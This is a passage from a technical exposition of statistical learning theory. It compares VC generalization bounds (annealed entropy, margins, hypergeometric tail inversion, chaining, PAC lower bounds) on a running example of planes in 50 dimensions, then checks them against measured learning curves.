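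This noise barely affects a typical learned plane. It matters only for planes that are almost exactly aligned with the noise directions or that almost touch a data point. A plane picked at random from the consistent ones still has an error rate of about 0.3%. The entropy counts a labelling in full even if the only planes that produce it are ones no sensible algorithm would choose.

Most real data don't lie exactly on one subspace, but *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) bounds the count for any set of points, using two numbers. The rank r is the dimension of the space that the points span, and the Kruskal rank s is the largest number such that every s of the points are linearly independent. If s = r, the count is Cover's with d = s. If 0 < s < r, the count lies strictly between Cover's counts for d = s and d = r.

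That range can be wide. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over five mutually perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces. Then s = 10 and r = 50, so the logarithm of the count on 4,000 points is between 62.5 and 262. A plane can label the points in each subspace independently of the others, so the exact value is the sum of the five subspaces' logarithms. That sum is 240, close to the upper end, so the bound improves only from 0.366 to 0.350 even though each input has just 10 degrees of freedom.

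Häberle and Bölcskei split low-dimensional data into pieces of this kind and require general position only within each piece. For sparse signals, which have at most s non-zero coordinates, the pieces are s-dimensional subspaces, and the count within a piece depends on s, not on the number of coordinates. For curved pieces, the count is higher if the piece spreads across more directions. The curve in Cover's count is an extreme case, because it is one-dimensional but points on it have the full count for 50 dimensions. So the entropy of a linear classifier depends on how many directions the data span, and a low intrinsic dimension doesn't by itself make it small.

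### Classes with infinite VC dimension

Step 6 loosens the bound most when the VC dimension is infinite. Convex sets in the plane are the standard example. For any number of points on a circle, the convex hull of any subset contains none of the others, so convex sets shatter the points. Therefore G(m) = m ln 2 for every m, and the distribution-free bound is vacuous at every sample size. But if the inputs have a density, the expected number of labellings is $2^{o(m)}$, so H_ann(m)/m → 0 and training error converges to true error. If the density is also bounded and confined to a bounded region, H_ann(m) is at most a constant times √m.

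The argument is easier to follow for a related class, the regions below a falling curve in the unit square. This class suits problems where increasing either of two measurements can only change the answer from 1 to 0. Its VC dimension is also infinite, because a falling staircase can separate any subset of points on the falling diagonal from the rest.

Suppose the inputs are uniform on the square, and divide it into a grid of 76 × 76 cells. The curve that bounds a region passes only through cells on a path that runs from the top left to the bottom right, moving right or down one cell at a time. Every point outside the path has a label that the path already determines, so only the points on it are free. There are fewer than $2^{152}$ paths, and each covers at most 2/76 of the square. Of 4,000 random points, about 105 fall on a given path. The expected number of ways to label them is at most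 $(1+2/76)^{4000}$, which is less than $e^{105.3}$. Multiplying the two factors gives

$$H_{ann}(4000)\;\le\;152\ln 2+105.3\;\approx\;211.$$

For m points and the best grid, the same argument gives about 3.3√m.

With 2,000 examples and no training errors, the bound is then 33%. This is lower than the 37% for planes in 50 dimensions, even though this class has an infinite VC dimension and theirs is 50.

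The rate depends on the density being bounded. If the sample's convex hull has $k$ corners, convex sets can label those corners in every possible way, so $N$ is at least $2^k$. For any exponent $a < 1$, there is a density for which the expected number of corners exceeds $m^a$ at infinitely many sample sizes $m$. The entropy per example still goes to zero in such cases, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly. Without some assumption on the density, we therefore know that the bound will eventually be useful, but not at what sample size.

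### Counting only labellings with a margin

The labellings that made the subspace example fragile all require a plane that passes very close to some of the points. If the noise has size one millionth, some points must lie within about a millionth of the plane. We can exclude these labellings by counting only those that some plane produces with a margin greater than a fixed κ. Opper calculated the annealed entropy of this restricted count for planes through the origin and Gaussian inputs. The distance of a Gaussian input from any such plane is normally distributed, so we can measure κ in standard deviations.

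Flipping a Gaussian input to the opposite side of the origin doesn't change its distribution, so all $2^m$ labellings are equally likely to be possible with margin κ. The expected number of such labellings is therefore $2^m$ times the probability that some plane has all m points on one side at a distance of more than κ. Opper expresses this condition through the largest-margin plane, whose normal vector is a weighted sum of the points lying exactly at the margin. He then averages over the inputs and evaluates the integral in the limit where m and d grow with m/d fixed. He doesn't need the replica method because he averages the count, not its logarithm. One step is heuristic, since he neglects the fluctuations of a determinant.

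The critical number of examples per dimension, α_c, is the point beyond which most labellings become impossible. It satisfies

$$\alpha_c\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(t+\kappa)^2\,dt=1.$$

Elizabeth Gardner had found this relation earlier with the replica method, and the agreement is somewhat reassuring about the heuristic step. The relation gives 2 examples per dimension for κ = 0, 0.52 for κ = 1 and 0.20 for κ = 2, and it approaches 1/κ² for larger margins.

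A general bound on the VC dimension of classifiers with margin κ also scales as 1/κ². The VC dimension is at most the smaller of R²/κ² + 1 and d, where R is the radius of a ball containing the inputs. For Gaussian inputs R² is about d, so the bound is below d only when κ exceeds 1. At κ = 2 it gives a critical value of about 0.5 examples per dimension, 2.5 times the exact value.

The difference is much larger for small margins and many examples. For 4,000 points in 50 dimensions, Opper's formula gives a capacity term of 269 at κ = 0 and 108 at κ = 0.05, while the VC dimension bound gives 269 at both. The term drops because the strip within 0.05 of a plane contains about 4% of Gaussian points, so the chance that all 4,000 points avoid it is about $0.96^{4000}\approx e^{-163}$, and 163 is close to the drop of 161. Above κ ≈ 0.08 the entropy is negative, which means that on average fewer than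 one labelling is possible with that margin, so most samples have none.

If we could put 108 into the VC bound, the bound would fall from 0.366 to 0.225. But as with any class, we have to fix κ before seeing the data. The count also assumes that all 2m points clear the margin, including the ghost sample, and we can check only the m training points. Opper refers to more complicated bounds for margins measured on the data, and expects his result to be at least qualitatively right for them. He also says the Gaussian entropy might be an upper limit for every distribution with inputs of the same length. A proof would turn his calculation into a bound that doesn't need Gaussian inputs.

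Pastore and colleagues treat the margin as one case of a more general idea. Separating points with margin κ is the same as separating balls of radius κ around them, so that each input becomes a small object whose points must all get the same label. Another such object is a pair of points at a fixed angle, which could stand for an image and a slightly altered copy of it. Let ψ be the probability that a random plane leaves both members of a pair on the same side. The recurrence for the expected number of labellings that split no pair is then

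$$C(p+1,d)=\psi\,C(p,d)+C(p,d-1)+(1-\psi)\,C(p,d-2).$$

With ψ = 1 this is Cover's recurrence. With ψ < 1 the count eventually shrinks roughly like $\psi^p$, because each new pair rules out the planes that would pass between its two points. As the sample grows, the entropy rises and then falls, while the bound from the VC dimension keeps rising. *Beyond the storage capacity* (2020) shows the same contrast between structured and unstructured data.

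The effect is large even for pairs that are close together. In 50 dimensions, with the two points in each pair 8° apart (ψ = 0.955), the count peaks at a little over 1,000 pairs. At 4,000 pairs its logarithm is about 80, compared with 262 for 4,000 single points.

This calculation has the same limitation as the one for margins. A plane that splits no pair in the training data may still split new pairs, and the VC bound must allow for such planes unless we excluded them in advance. Pastore and colleagues present the falling entropy as a sign of low generalisation error, which is a weaker claim than a bound.

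### Estimating the entropy from the sample

All of these calculations assume that we know the distribution. When we don't, we can count the labellings on the training inputs instead, because they are drawn from it. This count is useful because, as Boucheron and colleagues showed, its logarithm doesn't vary wildly from sample to sample.

Their proof uses two facts about $\log_2 N$. Removing one point from the sample at most halves the number of labellings, so it lowers $\log_2 N$ by at most 1. And if we remove each point in turn, putting it back before removing the next, the decreases add up to at most $\log_2 N$ itself. This second fact comes from an inequality about Shannon entropy due to Han. Together they imply that $\log_2 N$ is at least as concentrated as a Poisson variable with the same mean. If the mean is M, the probability of falling t or more below it is at most

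$$\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2M}\right).$$

So if M is 100, a typical deviation is at most about 10, whatever the class and the distribution.

The same argument shows that annealing increases the entropy by at most 44%. There is no such limit on how far G(m) can exceed H_ann(m). For regions below a decreasing curve and uniformly distributed inputs, G(m) is 0.69m while H_ann(m) is at most about 3.3√m, so their ratio grows without bound.

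Boucheron and colleagues then derive a bound with no unknown quantities in it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{6\ln N}{m}}+5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where N is the number of labellings on the m training inputs. In the running example ln N is 228 for the 2,000 training inputs, and the bound is 1.04. If the inputs lie on a 10-dimensional subspace, ln N is 56 and the bound is 0.63. Knowing the distribution would give 0.134.

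The 6 in the formula is a product of three factors. A factor of 2 covers the step from m points to 2m, another factor of 2 covers the chance that the observed logarithm is below its mean, and 1.5 covers the annealing. The authors say they didn't try to optimise the result. If we apply their inequalities one at a time to the subspace example, with the observed value of ln N, the bound falls to 0.34. Most of the remainder comes from the step from m to 2m, where the inequality allows the logarithm to double. For planes in 50 dimensions, the logarithm rises only from 228 to 262.

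Finding N is also a problem. Cover's formula gives it immediately for planes and points in general position. For other classes, we would in principle have to check whether some classifier produces each possible labelling of the training inputs. Estimating the entropy doesn't remove the difficulty with noisy subspaces, because a slightly noisy subspace gives the full count on the training inputs too.

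### A network for which the exact entropy is not enough

The annealed entropy seems promising for multilayer networks, because the number of ways they can label a set of inputs depends heavily on the inputs. Kowalczyk and Ferra, in *MLP Can Provably Generalize Much Better than VC-bounds Indicate* (1996), note that a network of sigmoidal units can have a VC dimension that grows as the square of its number of weights, w. Yet there is always a non-zero probability of drawing 2w + 2 inputs that the network can't shatter.

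Kowalczyk and Ferra's own result is about networks whose first hidden layer consists of threshold units, which output 0 or 1 depending on which side of a plane the input falls. Let w₁ be the number of connections into that layer. They choose input distributions concentrated close to a curve whose coordinates are polynomials, much like the one in Cover's count. Each unit's plane crosses the curve at most as many times as the unit has inputs. The network's output therefore jumps between 0 and 1 at most w₁ times along the curve, and the network can produce every such function.

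For functions of this kind we can calculate the true error of the worst classifier with no training errors. Let the correct label be 0 everywhere. A classifier with w₁ jumps can output 1 on w₁/2 separate intervals, and to avoid training errors each interval must fit between two neighbouring training points. The worst classifier fills the w₁/2 widest gaps. With α = m/w₁ training examples per first-layer connection, and in the limit of large networks, these gaps cover a fraction

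$$\frac{1+\ln(2\alpha)}{2\alpha}$$

of the inputs. The error therefore falls like 1/m apart from a logarithm. It is 28% at α = 6.2 and 12% at α = 20.

The VC dimension of these networks is of the order of w₁ times the logarithm of the number of first-layer units, so the number of examples per connection needed for the VC-dimension bound to be informative grows without limit as the network grows. In the limit, the bound is vacuous at every α. Using the entropy improves the bound, but only to a limited extent. On these inputs the network has at least as many labellings as the Sauer–Shelah sum for a class of VC dimension w₁/2, so even the exact entropy can't give a better bound than the standard one with w₁/2 as the VC dimension. That standard bound is vacuous up to α = 6.2 and is still about 39% at α = 20.

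The 28% and 12% are already figures for the worst consistent classifier on this distribution, so the remaining gap can't come from covering bad classifiers (step 1) or bad distributions (step 6). It must come from the steps in between. The distributions are artificial, and the result proves nothing about networks on ordinary data, but it shows that a bound can be far too high even when the labellings are counted exactly.

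To tighten the bound, Kowalczyk and Ferra count the labellings separately by the number of errors each one makes. Only a small share of the labellings make few errors, and those that make many have almost no chance of making none on the training half. Step 5 of the standard proof does not use either fact. By weighting each group by its own probability, Kowalczyk and Ferra get a bound that follows the true curve closely for the same class and distribution.

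## Tightening the tail inequality, the ghost sample and the logarithm

Kowalczyk and Ferra sharpened the bound by treating labellings that make few errors differently from those that make many, but only for input distributions they chose. Much of the same improvement holds for all distributions at once. In the running example, it lowers the 95% limit from 0.370 to 0.165 with the same growth function.

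### What the tail inequality gives away

The inequality in step 5 of the proof is far too loose for labellings with few errors. If a labelling gets K of the 4,000 examples wrong, the chance that none of those errors lands in the training half is roughly $2^{-K}$, while the inequality only bounds it by about $e^{-K^2/m}$.

The difference matters because the union bound adds up about $e^{269}$ chances, so each must be below about $10^{-119}$ for the total to stay under 5%. The exact chance falls to that level at K = 368, but the inequality's bound on it does so only at about K = 740, where the exact chance is around $10^{-260}$. The limit on the true error is essentially K/m, so the inequality alone doubles that limit.

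Like Hoeffding's inequality, it uses only the range of the values averaged (here 0 to 1) and so ignores how rare the errors are.

### Inverting the exact tail

Leboeuf and colleagues drop the inequality and compute the tail itself, much as Langford's held-out limit does with the binomial distribution. Suppose M examples contain K errors and we draw m of the examples at random for training. The chance of finding k errors or fewer among them is

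$$\mathrm{Hyp}(k,m,K,M)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{K}{j}\binom{M-K}{m-j}\bigg/\binom{M}{m}.$$

Their proof goes as follows.

1. Take a ghost sample of m′ examples, where m′ need not equal m, and let M = m + m′. Look for a limit ε(k) on the true error that depends on the number k of training errors. (The absolute bound adds the same amount to every training error. It also guards against training errors that are too high, which an upper limit doesn't need.)
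2. Suppose some classifier's true error exceeds its limit. Its ghost error is at least as high as its true error with probability above 1/4, provided the true error is more than 1/m′. So failures are at most four times as common as pairs of samples in which some classifier makes more than m′ε(k) ghost errors.
3. Shuffle the M examples and sum over the labellings, as in steps 3 and 4 of the standard proof.
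4. A labelling with K errors in total breaks its limit only if the number that land in the training sample is at or below some cutoff. The chance of this is a single hypergeometric tail, which needs no approximation.
5. Choose the limits so that each tail is at most δ/(4N), where N is the largest number of labellings on M points. The sum is then at most δ.

To use the result, find the smallest K for which Hyp(k, m, K, M) ≤ δ/(4N) and call it K\*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with k training errors satisfies

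$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\frac{K^*-1-k}{m'},$$

or 1/m′ if that is larger. There is no closed formula for K\*, but a bisection search finds it in about log₂ m′ steps.

In the running example with m′ = m = 2,000, K\* is 368 and the limit is 367/2,000, or about 0.184. Two simplifications of the tail would give 2E = 0.273, where E is the quantity from the standard formulas. This is half the relative bound of 4E. Most of the further drop to 0.184 comes from drawing without replacement. The training sample takes half of the 4,000 examples, and each draw that misses the errors raises the share of errors among those that remain. If we put each example back before drawing the next, the limit would be 0.256.

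### Choosing the size of the ghost sample

Vapnik's proof makes the ghost sample as large as the training sample, but nothing requires this. A larger ghost sample has an error closer to the true error, which helps. It also has more labellings, which hurts. The simplified formula for a classifier without training errors contains both effects:

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\left(1+\frac{m}{m'}\right)\frac{\ln 4+G(m+m')+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

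As m′ grows, the first factor falls from 2 towards 1, while G grows only logarithmically. In the running example, the best ghost sample size for the exact tail is 6,970, about 3.5 times m, which lowers the limit from 0.184 to 0.165. A ghost sample of 4m gives the same value to three decimals.

Leboeuf and colleagues computed the gain for 880 combinations of sample size, training error, VC dimension and confidence. It averaged 8.5%, and 10.3% when there were no training errors. The best ghost sample size is about 4m for training errors up to roughly 10%, but it can approach 100m when there are many errors. We have to fix the size before seeing the training error, because the proof uses one ghost sample for all classifiers, so in practice we have to guess how many errors to expect.

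*Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* had already used a "shadow sample" whose size can be any multiple of m, the number of training examples. In its example, with 1,000 training examples, VC dimension 10, 99% confidence and a training error of 20%, the upper bound on the shadow sample's error is 0.510 when the two samples are the same size, which is worse than guessing. Making the shadow sample four times as large lowers the bound to 0.487. Keeping the samples the same size but using a better variance term, proportional to r(1 − r) instead of r for a training error of r, lowers it from 0.510 to 0.453. The better variance term makes little difference when errors are rare.

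For the running example, the bounds compare as follows. All of them use the Sauer–Shelah formula for the growth function.

| Bound | Size of ghost sample | Limit on the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Vapnik, relative | 2,000 | 0.547 |
| Vapnik, absolute | 2,000 | 0.370 |
| Catoni | 32,000 | 0.300 |
| Leboeuf and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.184 |
| Leboeuf and colleagues | 6,970 | 0.165 |

So more than half of the original 0.370 did not come from counting labellings. The capacity term even rose, from 269 in the second row to 309 in the last, because the larger ghost sample has more labellings.

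The improvement also makes the bound useful with fewer examples. With 50 dimensions and no training errors, the new bound drops below one half at about 400 examples, while the absolute bound takes about 950. The gain is smaller when the training error is high, as expected, since the original inequality is loose only when errors are rare.

The bound of 0.165 is still about 11 times the typical error of a random consistent plane in the Gaussian model, and the ratio grows with more data. With a ghost sample the same size as the training sample, the ratio is about 12 at 2,000 examples and 18 at 20,000. The tail is now exact, so this growth comes from the logarithm in the capacity term.

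### The logarithm, and what it costs to remove it

For classifiers with a fixed training error rate, the absolute bound shrinks like $\sqrt{(d/m)\ln(m/d)}$. The logarithm comes from the union bound, which double counts similar labellings. A technique called chaining removes the logarithm by avoiding most of this double counting.

Chaining groups similar labellings together. Pick a set of representatives such that every labelling differs from one of them on at most a share $r^2$ of the points. Haussler showed that at most

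$$e(d+1)\left(\frac{2e}{r^2}\right)^{d}$$

representatives are enough, a number that doesn't depend on m at all. We can then write the deviation of any labelling as the deviation of a coarse representative plus a series of corrections, each moving to a closer representative. There are few coarse representatives, so the union bound over them is cheap. The fine corrections are numerous, but each one involves few points and therefore varies little. Adding up the levels gives a bound of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ with no logarithm, and this is the best possible rate for the worst distribution.

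Lugosi's explicit version of the bound, from 2002, has a leading factor of 24 and comes to about $51\sqrt{d/m}$ for d = 50. On the running example it gives a limit of 8.15 on an error that can't exceed 1, and it needs about 130,000 examples to fall below 1. Using simplifications that favour chaining, Leboeuf and colleagues calculated that it becomes tighter than Vapnik's bound at around $10^{335}$ examples per dimension.

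That number is so large because logarithms grow slowly. The absolute bound on the running example is only $2.3\sqrt{d/m}$, including the logarithm, and going from 2,000 examples to 2 million raises the 2.3 to about 3.5. ln(m/d) has to be in the hundreds before the logarithm outweighs a constant like 51. At a million examples and a training error of 10%, the hypergeometric bound has a worse rate than the chaining bound, but its allowance above the training error is less than a thirtieth as large.

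This applies to one explicit version of chaining, and a version with smaller constants may exist. Leboeuf and colleagues suggest combining chaining with their tail inversion as future work. But for someone computing a bound for a particular data set, the constant matters far more than the logarithm.

### What the worst distribution can force

VC bounds are nevertheless tight in their rates for the worst distribution. The relevant theory, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, concerns how many examples an algorithm needs to guarantee, for every distribution, a true error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

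Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, reviews the known lower bounds for noise-free labels. For ε up to 1/8 and confidence of at least 99%, any algorithm needs at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{d-1}{32\,\varepsilon},\;\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac1\delta\right\}$$

examples. So the guaranteed error can't shrink faster than d/m, and the standard VC bound for classifiers without training errors is within a logarithm of that.

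The lower bound is numerically weak. With d = 50 and m = 2,000, its first term rules out only guarantees below 0.08%, and its second only those below 0.23%. The Gaussian model gives a stronger limit, because according to the physicists' formula no method can average less than 1.1% there. So no method can guarantee less than that for every distribution.

For noisy labels, *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016) discusses the standard result. If m is at least 12.8d, then for every algorithm there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the chosen classifier is worse than the best one in the class by more than $\sqrt{d/(320m)}$. With our numbers, this is 0.9 percentage points. One textbook gave a much better constant, 1/8 in place of the 320, but this came from a calculation error, and the textbook's proof gives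 512.

This lower bound and the chaining bound both have rate $\sqrt{d/m}$, so they match up to a constant factor. Their constants, about 1/18 and 51, differ by a factor of over 900.

### Planes with and without an offset

The lower bounds above hold for any algorithm and contain no logarithm. A VC bound covers every classifier in the class at once, which could make the logarithm necessary. It is necessary for an artificial class that contains every labelling giving −1 to at most d points of a large finite set. It is less obvious whether the logarithm is also necessary for planes.

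Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, answered this for planes with an offset, meaning planes that need not pass through the origin. In two or more dimensions, there is a distribution for which, with constant probability, some plane without training errors has a true error of at least a constant times

$$\frac{d\ln(m/d)}{m}.$$

(Here d is the number of dimensions, one less than the VC dimension.)

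In 50 dimensions, the construction pairs up the coordinates to form 25 perpendicular planes and places k equally spaced points on a circle in each. The inputs are uniform on these points, and every correct label is 1. A single hyperplane with an offset can cut off one point from each circle in any selection of the circles and leave every other point on the correct side. If the sample misses a point, no training example contradicts a hyperplane that cuts off only that point.

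The logarithm comes from the coupon collector's problem. It takes about k ln k draws from a circle of k points to see them all, so the sample can miss a point even when the circle has fairly few. With fewer points, each has more probability, so the error is larger when the plane cuts off the missed one.

The proof guarantees a constant of only 1/144, with probability at least 1/15, which gives an error of at least 0.06% for 2,000 examples. Direct calculation gives a much larger error. With 31 points per circle, a sample of 2,000 misses at least one point on about 91% of the circles, so the worst plane consistent with the sample has an error of about 2.9%.

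The curve from Cover's count gives a still larger error for the planes through the origin of the running example. Put the inputs on $(1,t,\dots,t^{49})$ with every correct label equal to 1. A plane can change sign 49 times along the curve, so it can be wrong throughout 24 separate gaps between neighbouring training points without making a training error. The 24 widest gaps contain on average a share

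$$\frac{24}{m}\left(1+\ln\frac{m}{24}\right)\approx 6.5\%$$

of new inputs. This is the same kind of calculation as Kowalczyk and Ferra's for networks.

So no distribution-free 95% limit that covers every consistent plane can be much below 6.5% for this problem. The hypergeometric bound of 16.5% is therefore within a factor of about 2.5 of the best possible bound of its kind, while Vapnik's 37% is nearly six times the 6.5% figure. Tightening the proof further can't bring the limit near the 1.6% typical of the Gaussian model, which would take a different kind of guarantee.

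For noisy labels, Kontorovich and Larsen show that at a training error of R the gap can be of order $\sqrt{R\,d\ln(e/R)/m}$. This logarithm depends on the error, not on the number of examples, which explains how chaining can remove ln m although some logarithm is necessary. At R = 20% the logarithm is fixed at 2.6, so a bound without ln m is possible. As R shrinks towards d/m, the logarithm becomes ln(m/d).

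For lines through the origin in the plane, the bound has no logarithm of m. For any distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such line without training errors has a true error of at most ln(2/δ)/m. The label of a point depends only on its direction, so each classifier corresponds to a semicircle. A line that differs from the correct one mislabels points in two opposite wedges, which only grow as the line turns further away.

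We therefore need to consider only two pairs of wedges, one for turning clockwise and one for turning anticlockwise, each with probability at least ε. If a consistent line has an error above ε, one of these pairs contains no training examples, which happens with probability at most $2(1-\varepsilon)^m$.

With 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, this gives 0.18%. Lines through the origin produce exactly 8,000 labellings of 4,000 points, and the hypergeometric bound with that count gives 0.95%. The second figure is about five times larger because the union bound treats nested wedges as unrelated.

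The logarithm returns if we allow an offset or go to three dimensions, since planes through the origin in three dimensions can do everything that lines with an offset can do in two. With noisy labels, a guarantee for lines through the origin still has no logarithm if it covers only true errors within a factor of two of each other. Kontorovich and Larsen prove that a guarantee covering all levels of true error at once needs an extra ln ln m.

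### Algorithms that avoid the logarithm

Some consistent plane may have an error of order d ln(m/d)/m, but an algorithm doesn't have to choose it. Hanneke gave the first algorithm whose error is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/m for any class and any distribution with noise-free labels. It trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote.

The argument builds on an idea of Hans Simon's. Suppose one classifier has a true error of q. A second sample, independent of it, will have about qm examples in the region where the first classifier is wrong. A second classifier trained on that sample gets all of those examples right, so by the standard bound its error within the region is at most of order (d/(qm)) ln(qm/d). Multiply by q, and the chance that both are wrong on a new input is of order

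$$\frac dm\ln\frac{qm}{d}.$$

If q is already of order d/m, the logarithm is a constant. Hanneke's recursive way of splitting the data ensures that q is of this order, and a majority vote can only be wrong where many of the voters are wrong together.

Later work has made the algorithms much simpler. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proved the same rate for bagging, an old heuristic that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by voting. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) gives another optimal learner, with a different trade-off in computation. The simplest algorithm, from *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026), splits the data into three equal parts, trains any consistent classifier on each and takes the majority vote.

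These are results about rates, and their constants make them useless as numerical guarantees. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove a limit of $10^7(d+\ln(1/\delta))/m$. With d = 50 and 95% confidence, it drops below 1 only after about 530 million examples. (The algorithm itself may do well long before that.)

Voting also usually produces a classifier outside the class, since a majority vote of three planes isn't a plane. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) proves that, without voting, the largest-margin plane, which a support vector machine finds, has an error of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m. This answered a question Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised in 1974. The paper also shows which classes have an algorithm that achieves this error while staying inside the class. Roughly, there must be a fixed number k such that any set of labelled examples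 that no classifier in the class fits contains k or fewer examples that already can't be fitted together. Planes have this property.

The largest-margin plane avoids the logarithm because few examples determine it. In the running example, at most 50 training examples fix its position, and removing any other example does not move it. Suppose we draw 2,001 examples, remove one at random and train on the rest. The plane can misclassify the removed example only if that example was one of the 50, which has probability at most 50/2,001. The plane was not trained on the removed example, so its expected true error is at most 2.5%, whatever the distribution.

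This bound is on the average over samples, which is weaker than a limit at 95% confidence. The theorem of Bousquet and colleagues gives a limit at that confidence. The bound on the average holds on the curve above, where the worst consistent plane averages 6.5%.

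## Comparing the bound with measured learning curves

In the running example, the 1.6% error for a random consistent plane comes from a formula for Gaussian inputs. Most data have no such formula, but anyone who can collect more labelled examples can measure the error. A learning curve plots that error against the number of training examples, and we can use it to check both the level and the shape of the bound.

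### How to run the comparison

We can measure a learning curve by training a classifier on a sample of size m and counting its errors on fresh examples. We repeat this with new training samples, average the errors, and do the same for other values of m. We then compute the bound from the training errors of the same runs and see how the ratio of the bound to the measured error changes as m grows.

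A steady ratio of the bound to the measured error means the bound has the right shape but is too high by a constant factor. A rising ratio means the bound shrinks too slowly, as in the Gaussian model, where the ratio went from 10 at 500 examples to 64 at 200,000. The bound and the error can also move in opposite directions. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, cite a case where some bounds based on the size of a network's weights went up with more training data while the measured error went down. They argue that a bound should follow the error's trend as the training set grows. For deep networks, the error often falls as a power of the training set size m, with an exponent that depends mainly on the data set. A VC bound for classifiers without training errors shrinks roughly like 1/m on every data set, so it can't reproduce these differences.

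A learning curve shows an average, whereas the bound holds with 95% probability, but this matters less than one might expect. Kowalczyk, Szymanski and colleagues, in *Examples of learning curves from a modified VC-formalism*, convert one into the other. If Ψ(ε) limits the chance that some classifier without training errors has a true error of ε or more, then the worst such classifier has an average error of at most

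$$\int_0^1\min\big(1,\Psi(\varepsilon)\big)\,d\varepsilon.$$

For the running example this lowers the absolute bound from 0.370 to 0.369.

The range of sample sizes matters more. If a 1/m curve and an exponential curve agree at both ends of a range over which m doubles, the exponential is 6% higher in the middle, a difference easily lost in the noise. If m grows tenfold over the range, the exponential is 74% higher in the middle.

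### The level: a simulation from 2026

In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026) compared VC bounds with cross-validation on two-dimensional artificial data. The two classes were equally common, and each consisted of two Gaussian clusters. The classifier was logistic regression, which separates the classes with a line. At each of seven sample sizes from 50 to 5,000, Gorriz trained the classifier on 60 independent samples and estimated its true error from 10,000 fresh examples. Gorriz used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been the test set.

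The table gives the average 95% limits at the smallest and the largest size.

| Examples | True error | VC bound | Cross-validation, simple formula | Cross-validation, allowing for dependent folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.229 | 1.000 | 0.395 | 0.609 |
| 5,000 | 0.220 | 0.441 | 0.239 | 0.261 |

The VC bound was still 1 at 200 examples, 0.827 at 500 and 0.669 at 1,000. It did not fall below one half, the error rate of random guessing, until 5,000 examples.

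The simple formula is the textbook one for held-out data. It treats all the test results as independent, which they aren't, because the five training sets overlap. The last column allows for any dependence and in effect uses only one fold of the data as evidence. Both columns apply to the average error of the five classifiers trained on 80% of the data, not to the final classifier trained on all of it. At 5,000 examples, even the more cautious last column is only 4 points above the true error, while the VC bound is 22 points above it.

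But much of those 22 points comes from the constant in the bound. The reported values match a formula with $m\varepsilon^2/8$ in the exponent, as in the 1971 theorem. With $m\varepsilon^2$ and the same count of labellings, the bound at 5,000 examples would be about 0.30, and it would fall below one half at about 300 examples instead of 3,000. So anyone who reads that a VC bound failed should check which constant was used.

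In a second experiment, Gorriz kept 200 examples and made the problem harder in five steps. The true error of the fitted line rose from 0.03% to 14%, 36%, 38% and finally 50%. The VC bound rose from 0.907 to 0.999 and then stayed at 1. The penalty depends only on the sample size and the VC dimension, and it was 0.907 by itself, so the training error could make hardly any difference. The simple cross-validation limit rose from 0.087 on the easiest problem to 0.593 on the hardest.

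### The shape: Cohn and Tesauro's experiments

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro measured learning curves in 1990 to test whether average errors also fall faster than the bounds guarantee. They used two pairs of target functions.

- Majority: the inputs are 50 binary digits, and the correct label is 1 if more than half of them are 1.
- Real-valued threshold: the inputs are 50 numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if their sum exceeds 25.
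- Majority-XOR: the label is 1 if a 26th binary digit disagrees with the majority of the first 25.
- Threshold-XOR: the same, with real numbers in place of the first 25 digits.

A single linear unit can represent either function in the first pair, so Cohn and Tesauro used a network with 50 inputs and no hidden units. They trained 20 networks at each training-set size from 40 to 500 examples, in steps of 20. The XOR functions need hidden units, so for these they used 26 inputs and three hidden units, and trained 40 networks at each training-set size from 40 to 1,000 examples. They estimated each network's error on 2,048 fresh examples.

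They discarded the runs that had not fitted the training data after 50,000 passes. These made up 4% of the runs for majority, 8% for the real-valued threshold, 13% for the XOR version of majority and 6% for the XOR version of the threshold. They also varied the learning rate, the initial weights and other settings, but this changed at most the constants of the curves, not their form.

They used two plots to tell the shapes apart. If the error falls exponentially, its logarithm is a straight line in m. If it falls like B/(m + a), its reciprocal is a straight line in m. They fitted a line to each plot and compared r², the share of the variation that the line explains. Because r² alone doesn't show whether a curve is a plausible source of the data, they also repeatedly added noise of the measured size to each fitted curve, refitted it, and checked where the real r² fell among the simulated ones.

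On the real-valued threshold, the 1/m curve fitted better, with an r² of 0.996 against 0.943 for the exponential. On majority the exponential fitted better, with an r² of 0.982, and only 6% of the 1/m curve's artificial data sets gave a worse fit than the measured data. The XOR tasks followed the same pattern, with r² values of 0.997 for 1/m and 0.959 for the exponential on threshold-XOR, and 0.940 for 1/m and 0.994 for the exponential on majority-XOR. Cohn and Tesauro were more cautious about majority-XOR, because the test with artificial data didn't favour either curve and part of the decline looked slower than exponential.

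The two functions in the first pair use the same network and have the same VC dimension, so every VC bound is the same for both. The error curve for real inputs behaved like 1/m, matching the bound's shape, but the curve for binary inputs fell much faster.

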